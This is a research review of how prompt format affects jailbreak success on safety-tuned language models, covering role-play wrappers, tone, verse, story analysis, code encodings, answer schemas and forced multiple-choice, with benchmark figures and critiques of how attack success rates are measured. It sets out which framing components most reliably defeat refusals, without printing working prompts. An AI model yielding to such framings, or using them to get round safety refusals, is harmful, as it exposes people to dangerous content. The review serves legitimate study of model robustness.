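# How prompt format and template choice affect jailbreak success on safety-tuned models

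## What counts as a prompt format, and how is jailbreak success measured?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It learns to do this mostly from text scraped from the internet, much of it objectionable, so developers then train it to help with ordinary requests and decline harmful ones. This second stage is called safety tuning. A safety-tuned model usually refuses a plainly worded request for malware, but it may answer the same request when the user presents it as a scene in a play, a poem or a block of code. The way a request is presented is its format. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.

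In the best-known method of safety tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses and further training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Such training often gives a model what *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of the effect. It tested six models on 390 questions from 13 prohibited areas, with nothing added to the questions. Dolly, an open model without such training, answered about 86% of the time. The other five, which had learned either from human feedback or from the outputs of a model that had, answered between 41% and 60% of the time. Dolly differs in other ways too, so tuning may not explain the whole gap. The other five models' rates are high partly because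 the questions covered areas such as political lobbying and legal opinion, where the models refused much less often than they did on illegal activity.

A refusal is a response that declines the request, but some responses are hard to classify. Mazeika and colleagues test their judges on responses that open with a refusal and then do what the user asked. Shen and colleagues don't count a response as a successful jailbreak if it explains what something is when the question was how to make it. Many products also run a guard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or responses. A block by the classifier looks much like a refusal to the user, even if the main model had already written the answer.

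A prompt's content is what it requests, and its format is how the request is written. Someone can request the same bread recipe in one sentence, as a baker's explanation in a short story, or as a table with blank cells for the ingredients. A rule that turns one format into another is a transformation, or a "mutator" in *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026), whose examples include paraphrase, translation and fictional framing. Some jailbreaks leave the original request unchanged. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one that adds a string of tokens, found by a search algorithm using the model's internal gradients. This attack targets the same refusals, but it provides little evidence about the effect of switching between formats such as a question and a poem.

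### Three things called a template

Papers on jailbreaks use the word "template" for three different objects, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

A template is usually a wrapper, meaning reusable text that goes around a request, such as a persona, a scenario and instructions on how to answer. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines a jailbreak prompt as a "general template" in this sense. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (Kim, Na and Choi, 2025) writes the finished prompt as T(q), where q is the harmful request and T is the wrapper. Wrappers are also common outside the laboratory. *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Luong, Le and colleagues, 2024) identified five wrappers in a large collection of real user chats, each of which users had filled with more than 20 different requests.

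The wrapper around a harmful request can be a fixed template with one slot for the request, or a language model can write a new wrapper for each request. Fixed wrappers make experiments repeatable, but the resulting prompts all look alike. Generated wrappers are more varied, but Kim and colleagues point out that they may dilute the harmful request. Their own method keeps the wrapper's structure and has a model weave the request through it. To check that the request was still recognizable, they had GPT-4o read each finished prompt and pick the original request from a list of 22, which it did correctly 86.59% of the time. Even with a method designed to preserve the request, changing the format can obscure it, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from the model receiving a slightly different request.

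Most users never see the chat template, which is the text a chat program puts around their words before passing them to the model. As Zou and colleagues illustrate, the full text begins with a system instruction, marks off the user's turn, and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Users normally control only the words in their own turn, but someone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are available to download, can change the rest as well. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026) studies such changes. It measures the model's accuracy alongside its refusals, because a damaged template can also make the model worse at ordinary work.

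A request pattern is a fixed sentence with slots for its subject. Shen and colleagues generated their test questions by giving GPT-4 a request pattern for 30 questions, with one slot for the name of a prohibited area and another for its description. A wrapper may also have a slot, but a whole request goes into it. Filling the slots of a request pattern changes what the question is about, whereas changing the wrapper should not.

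### The standard experiment

A test of format needs a fixed list of harmful requests, a format to put them in, a target model, and a judge, which may be a person or a program. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalize the steps in *SoK*. A transformation T rewrites a harmful request P, which the model would normally refuse, as T(P). The model M returns a response R = M(T(P)), and the judge compares R with P and answers true or false. The judge is given P rather than T(P) because the transformation may make the original intent hard to recognize.

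The transformation T can leave the prompt unchanged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this as a special case, which supplies the baseline. They also count the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature (how randomly the model chooses each token) as part of the system under test. If these change along with the format, researchers cannot tell which change affected the result.

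The usual result is an attack success rate, or ASR. For n requests with one response each, it is

ASR = (number of requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer) / n

Suppose a tester sends a model ten harmful requests, first as plain questions and then as verse. The model gives harmful answers to one of the plain questions and four of the verse versions, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 10% for plain questions and 40% for verse. The measured effect of verse on this model is an increase of 30 percentage points.

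Now suppose the tester sends each of the ten verse requests three times. One request gets a harmful answer every time, four get one each, and the other five get none. Seven of the 30 responses are harmful, or 23%, but five of the ten requests, or 50%, got a harmful answer at least once. Researchers call both figures "attack success rate". Mazeika and colleagues use the share of test cases that succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) say in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that it is common to count a request as answered if the judge rates any of up to K responses a success.

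That second version rises with K even if the attack gets no better. If each draw (one attempt at one request) succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K draws is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of p = 0.01, where 90 draws have about a 60% chance of at least one success. They also measured a similar effect on Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. With one draw for each of 50 plainly worded requests, a judge based on another language model, Qwen3-30B, found no harmful answers. With 100 draws for each request, and no rewording, it found at least one harmful answer for half of them. So if a study tries a format many times and the plain question only once, some of the format's apparent effect will come from repetition.

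Chouldechova and colleagues compare this mistake to setting one drug's two-year survival rate against another's three-year rate. They say ASRs should be compared only if they estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and if the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately. The judge is a large part of the difficulty. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one type of attack had a success rate of 96.0% or 2.7%, depending on the judge.

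A baseline can also show that a format lowers the success rate. Shen and colleagues tested 55 wrappers on the early 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They report a success rate of 0.410 for plain questions, an average of 0.685 across the wrappers, and 0.998 for the most effective one. In some areas, however, such as political lobbying, plain questions did better than wrapped ones, because a few badly designed wrappers made the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered. The 0.998 is also the result for the best of the 55 wrappers, and one chosen at random would do much worse on average.

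### The lists of requests

Four public test sets recur in this research:

- AdvBench, by Zou and colleagues, contains 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and, as first described, 500 harmful instructions; later papers count 520 instructions.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard requests, 100 for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 110 that come with an image.
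- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, contains 313 forbidden questions in six categories, all with answers that a grader can check.
- JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each matched with a harmless request on the same topic.

The harmless half of JailbreakBench tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Chao and colleagues also supply standard system prompts and chat templates, so that different laboratories testing the same model use the same text around each request.

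The choice of list affects the result. AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues count 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520, so a format that works on that subject is counted as successful 24 times. Some other lists include questions that models answer without any jailbreak, and answers to those questions don't show that a format weakened a refusal. Researchers still use AdvBench. Bugnot and colleagues ran all 520 instructions in 2026, while Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates.

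StrongREJECT also changes what counts as success. Many earlier judges only checked that the model had not refused. Souly and colleagues have a language model rate each response for how specific and how convincing it is, put both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and compute

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response that does not refuse, with ratings of 0.75 and 0.5, scores 0.625. Fluent nonsense scores 0, the same as a refusal. This suits the study of formats, because an unusual format may well get past a refusal and produce an answer of no use to anyone. An average of these scores is not an ASR, however. To get one, a tester has to pick a cut-off, as Nguyen and colleagues did at 0.5.

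### From shared prompts to catalogues

Users were working on prompt formats before researchers were. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and people began trading jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord almost at once. The best known was a persona called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", which Bugnot and colleagues credit to a Reddit user. Shen and colleagues later gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. Most of the 803 accounts that shared these jailbreaks posted only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Most were close in meaning to harmless prompts that ask a model to play a character in a game, which makes them hard to filter out by meaning alone. The group closest to the original DAN first appeared in the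 data in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October of that year.

The first academic catalogues appeared within months. In May 2023, Liu and colleagues sorted 78 prompts from a public collection into ten patterns under three headings: pretending, which changes the setting of the conversation but keeps its purpose; attention shifting, which changes both; and privilege escalation, which tries to lift the restrictions directly. Pretending appeared in 97.44% of the prompts. The team ran every prompt with 40 prohibited questions, five times each on two OpenAI models, and judged the 31,200 results by hand. Shen and colleagues followed in August with their larger collection and more models. They later found that after OpenAI updated ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71% of the prompts they tested had success rates below 0.1, although paraphrased versions did better. Success rates for GPT-3.5,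 the first GPT-4 and the small open models of 2023 are now out of date. Newer models are generally more resistant to jailbreaks, as Bugnot and colleagues found when they compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but even the more resistant models answered some of the rewritten requests.

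## How much do role-play, fiction and literary style change refusal?

A user can change the natural-language framing of a harmful request by putting a story, a role or a tone of voice around it, or by rewriting the request itself, for example as a poem. The first method is easier to study because the request stays the same word for word. A rewrite also changes the request's vocabulary, length and sometimes clarity, so it is harder to tell how much of any difference in refusal comes from the format.

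### Role-play around an unchanged request

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote four wrappers that cast the model as a professional, describe an assignment and end with instructions on how to answer. One has an academic setting, one a military setting, one a security exercise and one a historical case study. The harmful request stays plainly visible in all four. The team sent four open-weight models 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, first on their own and then inside each wrapper. The models are small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and date from 2024 and 2025. These are their refusal rates, with the role-play figures averaged over the four wrappers:

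| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, role-play | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% without the wrappers and from 0% to 10.4% with them. Some wrappers worked better than others. Llama refused 21.0% of the HarmBench requests with one wrapper but only 1.0% with another. Qwen3 refused no requests with any of the four.

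Role-play also reduced over-refusal. Each request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic and in the same grammatical form. Gemma refused 18.1% of the harmless AdvBench counterparts without a wrapper and less than 1% with any wrapper. Role-play seems to make this model less likely to refuse any request, harmful or not.

In the table, the plain requests to three of the four models came with a standard system message telling the model to be helpful, but the role-play prompts did not, so the comparison changes two things at once. Gemma is the exception because its chat template does not accept system messages. Its refusals on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2% with role-play.

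The other problem is that, for every model except Qwen3, the team counted refusals with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. This can miscount, and a response that isn't a refusal may still be useless or harmless. In a later experiment on 257 AdvBench requests, with language models as judges, Chowdhury and colleagues found that Gemma refused 98.8% of plain requests, compared with 52.7% in the earlier one. The requests, the responses and the method of judging all differed, so it isn't clear which explains the gap. But Gemma's 52.7% is the low end of the plain-request range, and it may well be too low.

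### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

That later experiment avoids the problem with the system message and shows which parts of the role-play matter. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona for the model, a scenario that presents the request as part of a situation, and closing instructions on the task, the rules and the form of the answer. They then tested all eight combinations of these three parts, from the bare request to the complete wrapper. They kept the request, the wording and order of the parts, and the treatment of the system message the same throughout.

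With 457 requests, four wrappers, four models and eight combinations, this produced 58,496 responses. The judge sorted them into refusals, harmful answers and a third group that includes safe discussion and answers with too little substance to help anyone. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the results were:

| Text around the request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
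| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

The scenario alone raises the rate of harmful answers by 5.4 percentage points, and the instructions alone raise it by 12.5. If the two effects simply added up, a prompt with both would get harmful answers about 32% of the time, but the actual rate is 65.8%.

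The pattern is the same with Qwen3 included. Across all four models, adding the scenario to a prompt that already has the instructions raises the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points. Adding the instructions to a prompt that already has the scenario raises it by 53.7 points, and adding the persona to both raises it by 12.4 points. Each figure has a sampling error of less than two points either way. Testing each of the three parts alone would have shown little effect from any of them.

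In the three-model results, a persona adds 31.2 points to the scenario alone and 24.5 to the instructions alone. It adds less, 12.4 points, when both are present. One likely reason is that the models already give harmful answers to about two thirds of the requests without the persona, which leaves less room for an increase. Any two of the three parts get harmful answers about half the time or more.

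Prompts with similar refusal rates can also differ in how often they get harmful answers. Combining a persona with a scenario gives a refusal rate of 23.6%, and combining a scenario with closing instructions gives 23.7%, but the first gets harmful answers 50.5% of the time and the second 65.8%. This is probably because the closing instructions call for specifics. Without them, a model that doesn't refuse is more likely to write something vague or harmless.

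These results depend on the judge, which marked 9,302 of the responses, about 16%, as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects with every uncertain response, and every response in the third group, given the label least favourable to their findings. The 38.4 points would shrink to 9.9 and the 53.7 to 17.9, while the effect of the persona could lie anywhere between −26.5 and +46.3. Errors this one-sided are very unlikely, but the calculation shows that the effect of combining scenario and instructions is much more certain than the extra effect of the persona. The team did not have people check a representative sample of the labels.

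The missing system message can't account for much of the effect of role-play. The first and last rows of the table repeat the original comparison with the system message handled the same way in both, and refusals still fall from 78.0% to 4.4%. The rate of harmful answers rises from 0–4.5%, depending on the model, to 85.9–97.3% on AdvBench, and from 14.5–35.4% to 67.9–86.0% on HarmBench.

Results from small models may exaggerate the effect on larger ones, though the evidence comes from one wrapper and one larger model. On Llama-3.1-70B, the security-exercise wrapper reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 95.0% to 64.8% and raised harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%. With the same wrapper, the 8B model from the same family refused only 8.5% of the requests. Letting a model reason before it answers made little difference. Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on still gave harmful answers to 91.1%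 of wrapped AdvBench requests and 87.9% of wrapped HarmBench requests.

The effect also appeared when a program, rather than the researchers, wrote the role-play prompts. It generated three for each of 50 AdvBench requests. Depending on the model, 46% to 62% of the requests got a refusal when asked plainly but a harmful answer to at least one of the three prompts. These rates count success on any of three attempts, so they are not comparable with the single-wrapper figures.

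### Tone of voice

A framing can be much slighter than a role-play, such as a change of tone. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested eleven tones, including fearful, curious, polite, flattering and threatening. They took 512 requests from three collections and inserted each one unchanged into a fixed sentence that carried the tone. They also had GPT-4.1 rewrite each whole request in the same tone. The 16 target models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Grok 4, and another copy of GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

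The largest increase, just over 57 percentage points, was for Llama-3.2-3B, where the jailbreak success rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% for plain versions to 64.5% for rewritten ones. Averaged over all 16 models, the HarmBench success rate was 10.4% for plain requests, 19.8% with fixed sentences and 36.1% with rewrites.

However, these figures appear to count a request as answered if any one of the eleven tones worked. Single tones score far lower. On HarmBench, they range from 2.3% for a passive-aggressive tone to 13.8% for a curious one, and only three (curious, fearful and compassionate) exceed the 10.4% for plain requests. On another collection, every tone scores between 9.7% and 12.8%, while plain requests average 32.1%. Either most tones make models refuse more, or the two sets of figures are not comparable. In both cases, much of the 57-point increase probably comes from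 having eleven chances, so it is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks once in a fearful tone.

The difference between the two methods is more informative, since both had the same eleven chances. Fixed sentences raised the average HarmBench rate by about 9 points and rewrites by about 26. Panda and Rai suggest that rewrites resemble natural speech, which makes them harder to distinguish from innocent requests. Another possibility is that GPT-4.1 softened the harmful wording while changing the tone, which the fixed sentences could not do because they left the request unchanged.

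### Verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues tested poems on 25 models from nine developers. These included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models at the time, though newer models have since replaced them. Each model received each prompt once, with no follow-up, under the developer's default safety settings.

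The study has two parts that support different conclusions. In the first, the team wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian. Each is a short scene that ends with an explicit instruction on a subject such as weapons, hacking or manipulation. On average, the models gave unsafe responses to 62% of the poems, with rates for individual models ranging from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team reports no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% doesn't show how much the verse added.

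The second part does have a prose baseline. The team took 1,200 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of harm, from privacy violations to weapons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turned each prompt into verse in a single step, using five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The average success rate was 8.08% for the prose and 43.07% for the verse.

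Results varied widely around that average. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 9.90% for prose to 72.04% for verse in DeepSeek's own models, and from 8.86% to 65.76% in Google's. OpenAI's rose from 1.76% to 8.71% and Anthropic's from 2.11% to 5.24%. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave fewer unsafe responses to verse than to prose. The abstract's claim that verse is up to 18 times as successful as prose fits Qwen3 Max, which went from 2.93% to 55.44%. Across all 25 models, the ratio is a little over five.

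The increase from using verse varied less by subject than by model. It ranged from 25 points for sexual content to 45 for privacy. Verse had an effect for every kind of harm, which suggests a more general cause than gaps in the training for a few subjects.

Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that the smaller models in a family tended to refuse the hand-written poems more often. GPT-5 answered 10% of them, GPT-5 mini 5% and GPT-5 nano none, but these differences amount to only one or two poems out of 20. The researchers suggest that a smaller model may fail to understand the request in a poem, in which case some of the apparent safety of small models comes from incomprehension.

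In *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, a commentary on the study, Queiroz (2025) accepts that the effect is robust but argues that its cause is unknown. The study does not vary metre, rhyme, line breaks or figures of speech separately. Poems are also more complex and more unusual than plain questions, and either difference could explain the effect. Queiroz adds that outsiders can't check the poems, which the team has withheld for safety reasons, and that language models both wrote most of the poems and judged the responses. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 1,200 poems, was one of the three judges and was also one of the 25 models tested. However, five people also labelled a sample of 600 responses, and the team reports strong agreement between their labels and the panel's.

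### Which features of a poem matter

Several members of the same team investigated the cause in a follow-up on Qwen3-14B, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026). They gave the model 1,197 of the AILuminate prompts in prose and 1,200 verse versions written by DeepSeek-R1. The success rate was 10.44% for prose and 46.92% for verse. This 36-point gap is close to the average gap for the 25 models in the earlier study.

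They then tried to find out which poetic devices produce the gap. They listed sound effects such as alliteration, word choice, sentence structure, rhyme, metre, stanza form, and imagery. For each device or combination, they took 30 pairs of prompts. They removed the device from poems that had got an unsafe answer, to see whether the model would now refuse, and added it to prose that the model had refused, to see whether it would now answer. They counted a device as a cause only if it changed the outcome consistently.

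No single poetic device passed. On average, adding or removing one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. When the researchers removed the rhyme from 30 poems, five began to get refusals. In one example, the model kept giving unsafe answers as they removed one device after another from a poem, and it refused only when almost nothing poetic was left.

Adding rhyme to prose turned seven of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. The researchers concluded that rhyme was not the reason in any of the seven, because to make the lines rhyme they had replaced words that typically trigger refusals.

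Sorokoletova and colleagues tested vocabulary directly by moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose versions into the poems. This consistently changed the outcomes. Swapping in fairly neutral words did not, which suggests that the explicit terms mattered and not just the rewording. They conclude that a successful poem accumulates unusual features while avoiding explicit vocabulary.

The claim about vocabulary has better support than the claim that unusual features add up. The evidence for the second claim comes largely from examples like the poem above, and devices are hard to remove separately because taking out a rhyme also changes the sound, the rhythm and often the words. The vocabulary result is also limited, since it comes from 30 pairs and one model, and the paper doesn't report how many outcomes changed.

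### From verse to folktales

In a second follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short science-fiction stories containing harmful material and asked models to analyse the plots using a scheme that folklorist Vladimir Propp devised for Russian folktales. They tested the 25 models from the poetry study and Gemini 3 Pro. The average success rate was 71.3%, compared with 62% for the hand-written poems.

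Some models that had done well against poems did worse against stories. The three GPT-5 models gave unsafe responses to between 0% and 10% of the hand-written poems and between 35% and 43% of the stories. But the stories and poems contain different requests, so the comparison doesn't show that stories are more effective than poems.

The folktale study can't show how much the format contributes. Bisconti and colleagues predicted that the stories would succeed more often than the same requests put directly or as ordinary fiction, but they report no results for either. The task also changes with the format, since the model has to analyse a text instead of answering a question. Each story already contains some of the harmful material, so a model that faithfully summarises the story could get an "unsafe" label for repeating what the user wrote.

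It is also unclear which stories the 71.3% covers. The results by model are for all 40 stories, according to their heading, while the results by developer, kind of harm and model size are for the ten most successful. Yet the overall figure is the same in all of them. If it comes from the best ten, a typical story succeeded less often.

When models in the study refused, they rarely pointed to the harmful content in the story, which is useful to know even without a baseline. Bisconti and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from general caution about an odd prompt. A model that refuses for that reason would probably also refuse some harmless requests for literary analysis, though the study did not test this.

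### Is this still an effect of format?

A role-play wrapper can add content of its own, so the role-play experiments may not test format alone, even though the harmful request is identical in every version. Chowdhury and colleagues took requests on the same topics as the AdvBench ones, but with the harmful aim removed, and put them into two of their wrappers, the military one and the security exercise. They used the scenario and the instructions without the persona. The judge found harmful content in 32% to 43% of responses, depending on the model.

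The team can't say whether the models drifted into harmful material or the judge mistook defensive advice for it. If the models did drift, the wrappers were in effect prompting them for attack methods, whatever request they contained, and some of the harmful answers to harmful requests would be answers to the wrapper. The finding that the models stopped refusing would still hold, but "the same request in a different format" would describe the prompts less exactly.

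Putting a request into verse changes its wording. A poem that replaces the name of a dangerous thing with an image is still the same request if the reader understands the image, so vocabulary can be considered part of the format. But if the change in vocabulary is what raises success rates, the effect has little to do with poetry, and a prose paraphrase that avoided the same words might work about as well. The vocabulary test on Qwen3-14B points in this direction, as do the tone experiments, where rewriting a request raised success rates far more than putting a sentence around it.

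The poems in the Qwen3-14B study are also, on average, 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts. Neither poetry study compares its poems with prose of equal length, so it is unknown how well a long, roundabout prose version would have worked.

Part of the gap between verse and prose may come from a clearer demand for practical detail in the poems. Bisconti and colleagues say the conversion to verse in their study changed only the style and did not enrich the harmful content. But the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 that Sorokoletova and colleagues print for their 1,200 poems were to disguise the original request and include a request for practical guidance, which the prose prompts did not necessarily contain. In the role-play experiment, instructions about the answer raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.5 points without any role-play.

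One small test, unlike the larger ones, found little difference between verse and prose. Before their main experiment, Sorokoletova and colleagues hand-labelled the responses to 20 other pairs of poems and prose prompts with the same intent. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to seven of the poems and six of the prose prompts. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect, and the main experiment had 60 times as many. But the prose prompts drew unsafe responses much more often here than in the main experiment (30% against 10%), which shows how much the apparent effect of verse depends on the prose it is compared with.

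An experiment could separate these explanations, as the eight-way test separated the parts of a role-play, by writing each request in four versions of equal length: prose and verse, each with and without explicit vocabulary. If verse itself mattered, it would raise the success rate even when the explicit words remained. The vocabulary test on 30 pairs comes closest to this design, and there the poems lost much of their advantage when the explicit words were restored.

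## How much do code, data structures and fixed answer forms change refusal?

Unlike role-play and verse, some prompt formats look more like a program or a questionnaire than ordinary writing. A user can write the request as code or data, ask for the answer in a fixed form such as named fields, or put the request in a numbered list with other questions. Researchers often combine these, for example by writing the request as code and also specifying the form of the answer.

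### Requests written as code

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early study, but it is now mostly of historical interest because the eight models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024. It turned each AdvBench instruction into an unfinished program. To complete the program, the model had to recover the request from one data structure and write its answer into another. The study made one attempt per request and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

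Jailbreak success depended on how the program stored the request. The average success rate was 51% when the request was a single string, and 68% and 78% with two structures that split it into separate words. The programming language also mattered: on a subset of 50 requests, each stored as a single string, the success rate against Claude 2 was 24% in Python, 72% in C++ and 74% in Go. The requests were the same in all three languages, so this is a fairly clean effect of format.

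Ren and colleagues suggest that refusal weakens in programming languages that are rarer in the training data, such as Go. That fits one version of GPT-4, where attacks succeeded 12% of the time in Python, 16% in C++ and 40% in Go. It fits Claude 2 less well, because attacks in C++, which is also a common language, succeeded almost as often as those in Go.

To test whether the presence of code alone makes a difference, the team put a harmless sorting program before plain requests to GPT-4 and Claude 2. The success rate stayed at 0%, compared with 32% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 2 when the request was inside the program.

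However, this comparison changed both the form of the request and the form of the answer. The program gave the model a list to fill with detailed steps, which the plain request did not. When the team asked for the steps in a comment instead, the rate for Claude 2 fell from 24% to 10%, so some of the effect came from the answer form.

As with the poems, some models appeared safer partly because they couldn't understand an unusual encoding. The attack success rate on Llama 2-7B fell from 88% to 54% with the structure that was most effective on average, because smaller models tended to mistake the first word of the request for the whole task.

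Later tests of the same method found lower success rates. *MultiCodeAttack* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran it on eight models, most of them newer, and its best version averaged 43%. On GPT-3.5, one of the eight, it succeeded 28% of the time, compared with at least 84% in the original study. The two studies used different judges and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. The choice of judge could matter a good deal. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), which tries code formats repeatedly against a defended model, the success rates from two judges of the same responses differ by up to 40 percentage points.

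Sun and colleagues also found large differences between programming languages with another fixed code template. On GPT-4o, the template succeeded 64% of the time in Python and 16% in JavaScript. Both languages are very common, and Python had the lowest rates in the 2024 study, so it seems unlikely that any one language is generally the safest.

Code can still make a difference with more recent models. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with a 2024 method that combines code with a kind of encryption. The three models gave no harmful answers to the JailbreakBench requests in plain form, but with this method the rate of harmful answers ranged from 12% to 85%, depending on the model. Because the encryption hides the wording of the request, these figures don't show the effect of code alone.

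### Answers that must fit a form

A schema lists the fields an answer must have and what each can contain. A schema for recipes might have a title, a list of ingredients and numbered steps.

In *BreakFun*, Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas put the JailbreakBench requests into a prompt with an innocent introduction, a schema and instructions to reason step by step. The average success rate was 89% across 13 models released between 2023 and 2025. It was about 98% for the seven models they ran themselves and 78% for the six they reached through a provider's interface, which may add its own filters. They counted a response as a refusal if the model filled in the schema with instructions for something harmless, such as baking a cake.

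They then removed one part of the prompt at a time on three models they ran themselves (Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3-12B). The full prompt got harmful answers to 95% of requests on average. Removing the schema reduced this the most, to 46%, compared with 78% without the step-by-step instructions and 89% without the introduction.

The main results don't include plain requests, so it isn't clear how much of that 46% the models would have answered anyway. It may be very little, because Kim and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered only 2% of the same list in plain form, though they used a different judge.

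Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas wrote a separate schema for each of the ten kinds of harm, with fields for the relevant details. Removing the schema therefore removes the requests for those details as well as the structure. A better test of structure would be to request the same details in an ordinary sentence.

Multiple-choice questions are a more restrictive kind of form. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and English, each with four harmful options and no way to decline. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how often responses contained concrete harmful detail. A response that only chose a letter did not count. On average, about 5% of responses contained such detail when they asked the questions without options. When they told the models to choose an option and explain why,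 the rate was 53% in Chinese and 52% in English.

Their controls suggest that the options matter more than the request for an explanation. A looser measure also counts responses that argue for a harmful option without giving concrete detail. By that measure, GPT-4o's rate on the Chinese questions rose from 1% for open questions to 31% for the forced choice. Removing the request for an explanation lowered the rate only to 30%, while removing the options lowered it to 8.7%.

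In another control, the team kept the harmful questions but replaced the four options with harmless ones. Concrete harmful answers fell from 27–71%, depending on the model and language, to 2% or less, although the models still usually chose an option. The form therefore seems to get models to choose something, while much of the harm depends on the options the user supplied. Similarly, the stories in the folktale study already contained harmful material. A model that explains why one of the user's options would work may provide less harmful information than one that answers an open question.

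The most informative control kept the question and the four harmful options but added a fifth option to refuse. On the English questions, by the looser measure, GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.3% to 1.3%, Qwen3-Max's from 66.0% to 1.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 96.7% to 6.7%. For these models, the lack of a refusal option seems to explain most of the original rate. Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed, from 70.0% to 64.7%, because it chose the refusal option only 2% of the time.

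Asking for more detail helped the attacker in some experiments and hurt in others. When the prompt also asked for a concrete procedure, the average attack success rate on the Chinese questions fell by 21 points, and Llama's fell from 78% to 6%. But in the role-play experiments, instructions that called for specifics led to more harmful answers. Perhaps a request for a procedure makes the harm more obvious when nothing else in the prompt disguises it.

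The choice of questions matters too. GPT-5's highest rate was 1.7% on Chinese questions written by people and 82.7% on Chinese questions written by GPT-5. Chen and colleagues note that the generated questions may be closer to the boundary between harmful and acceptable. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the multiple-choice form had a stronger effect on the generated questions.

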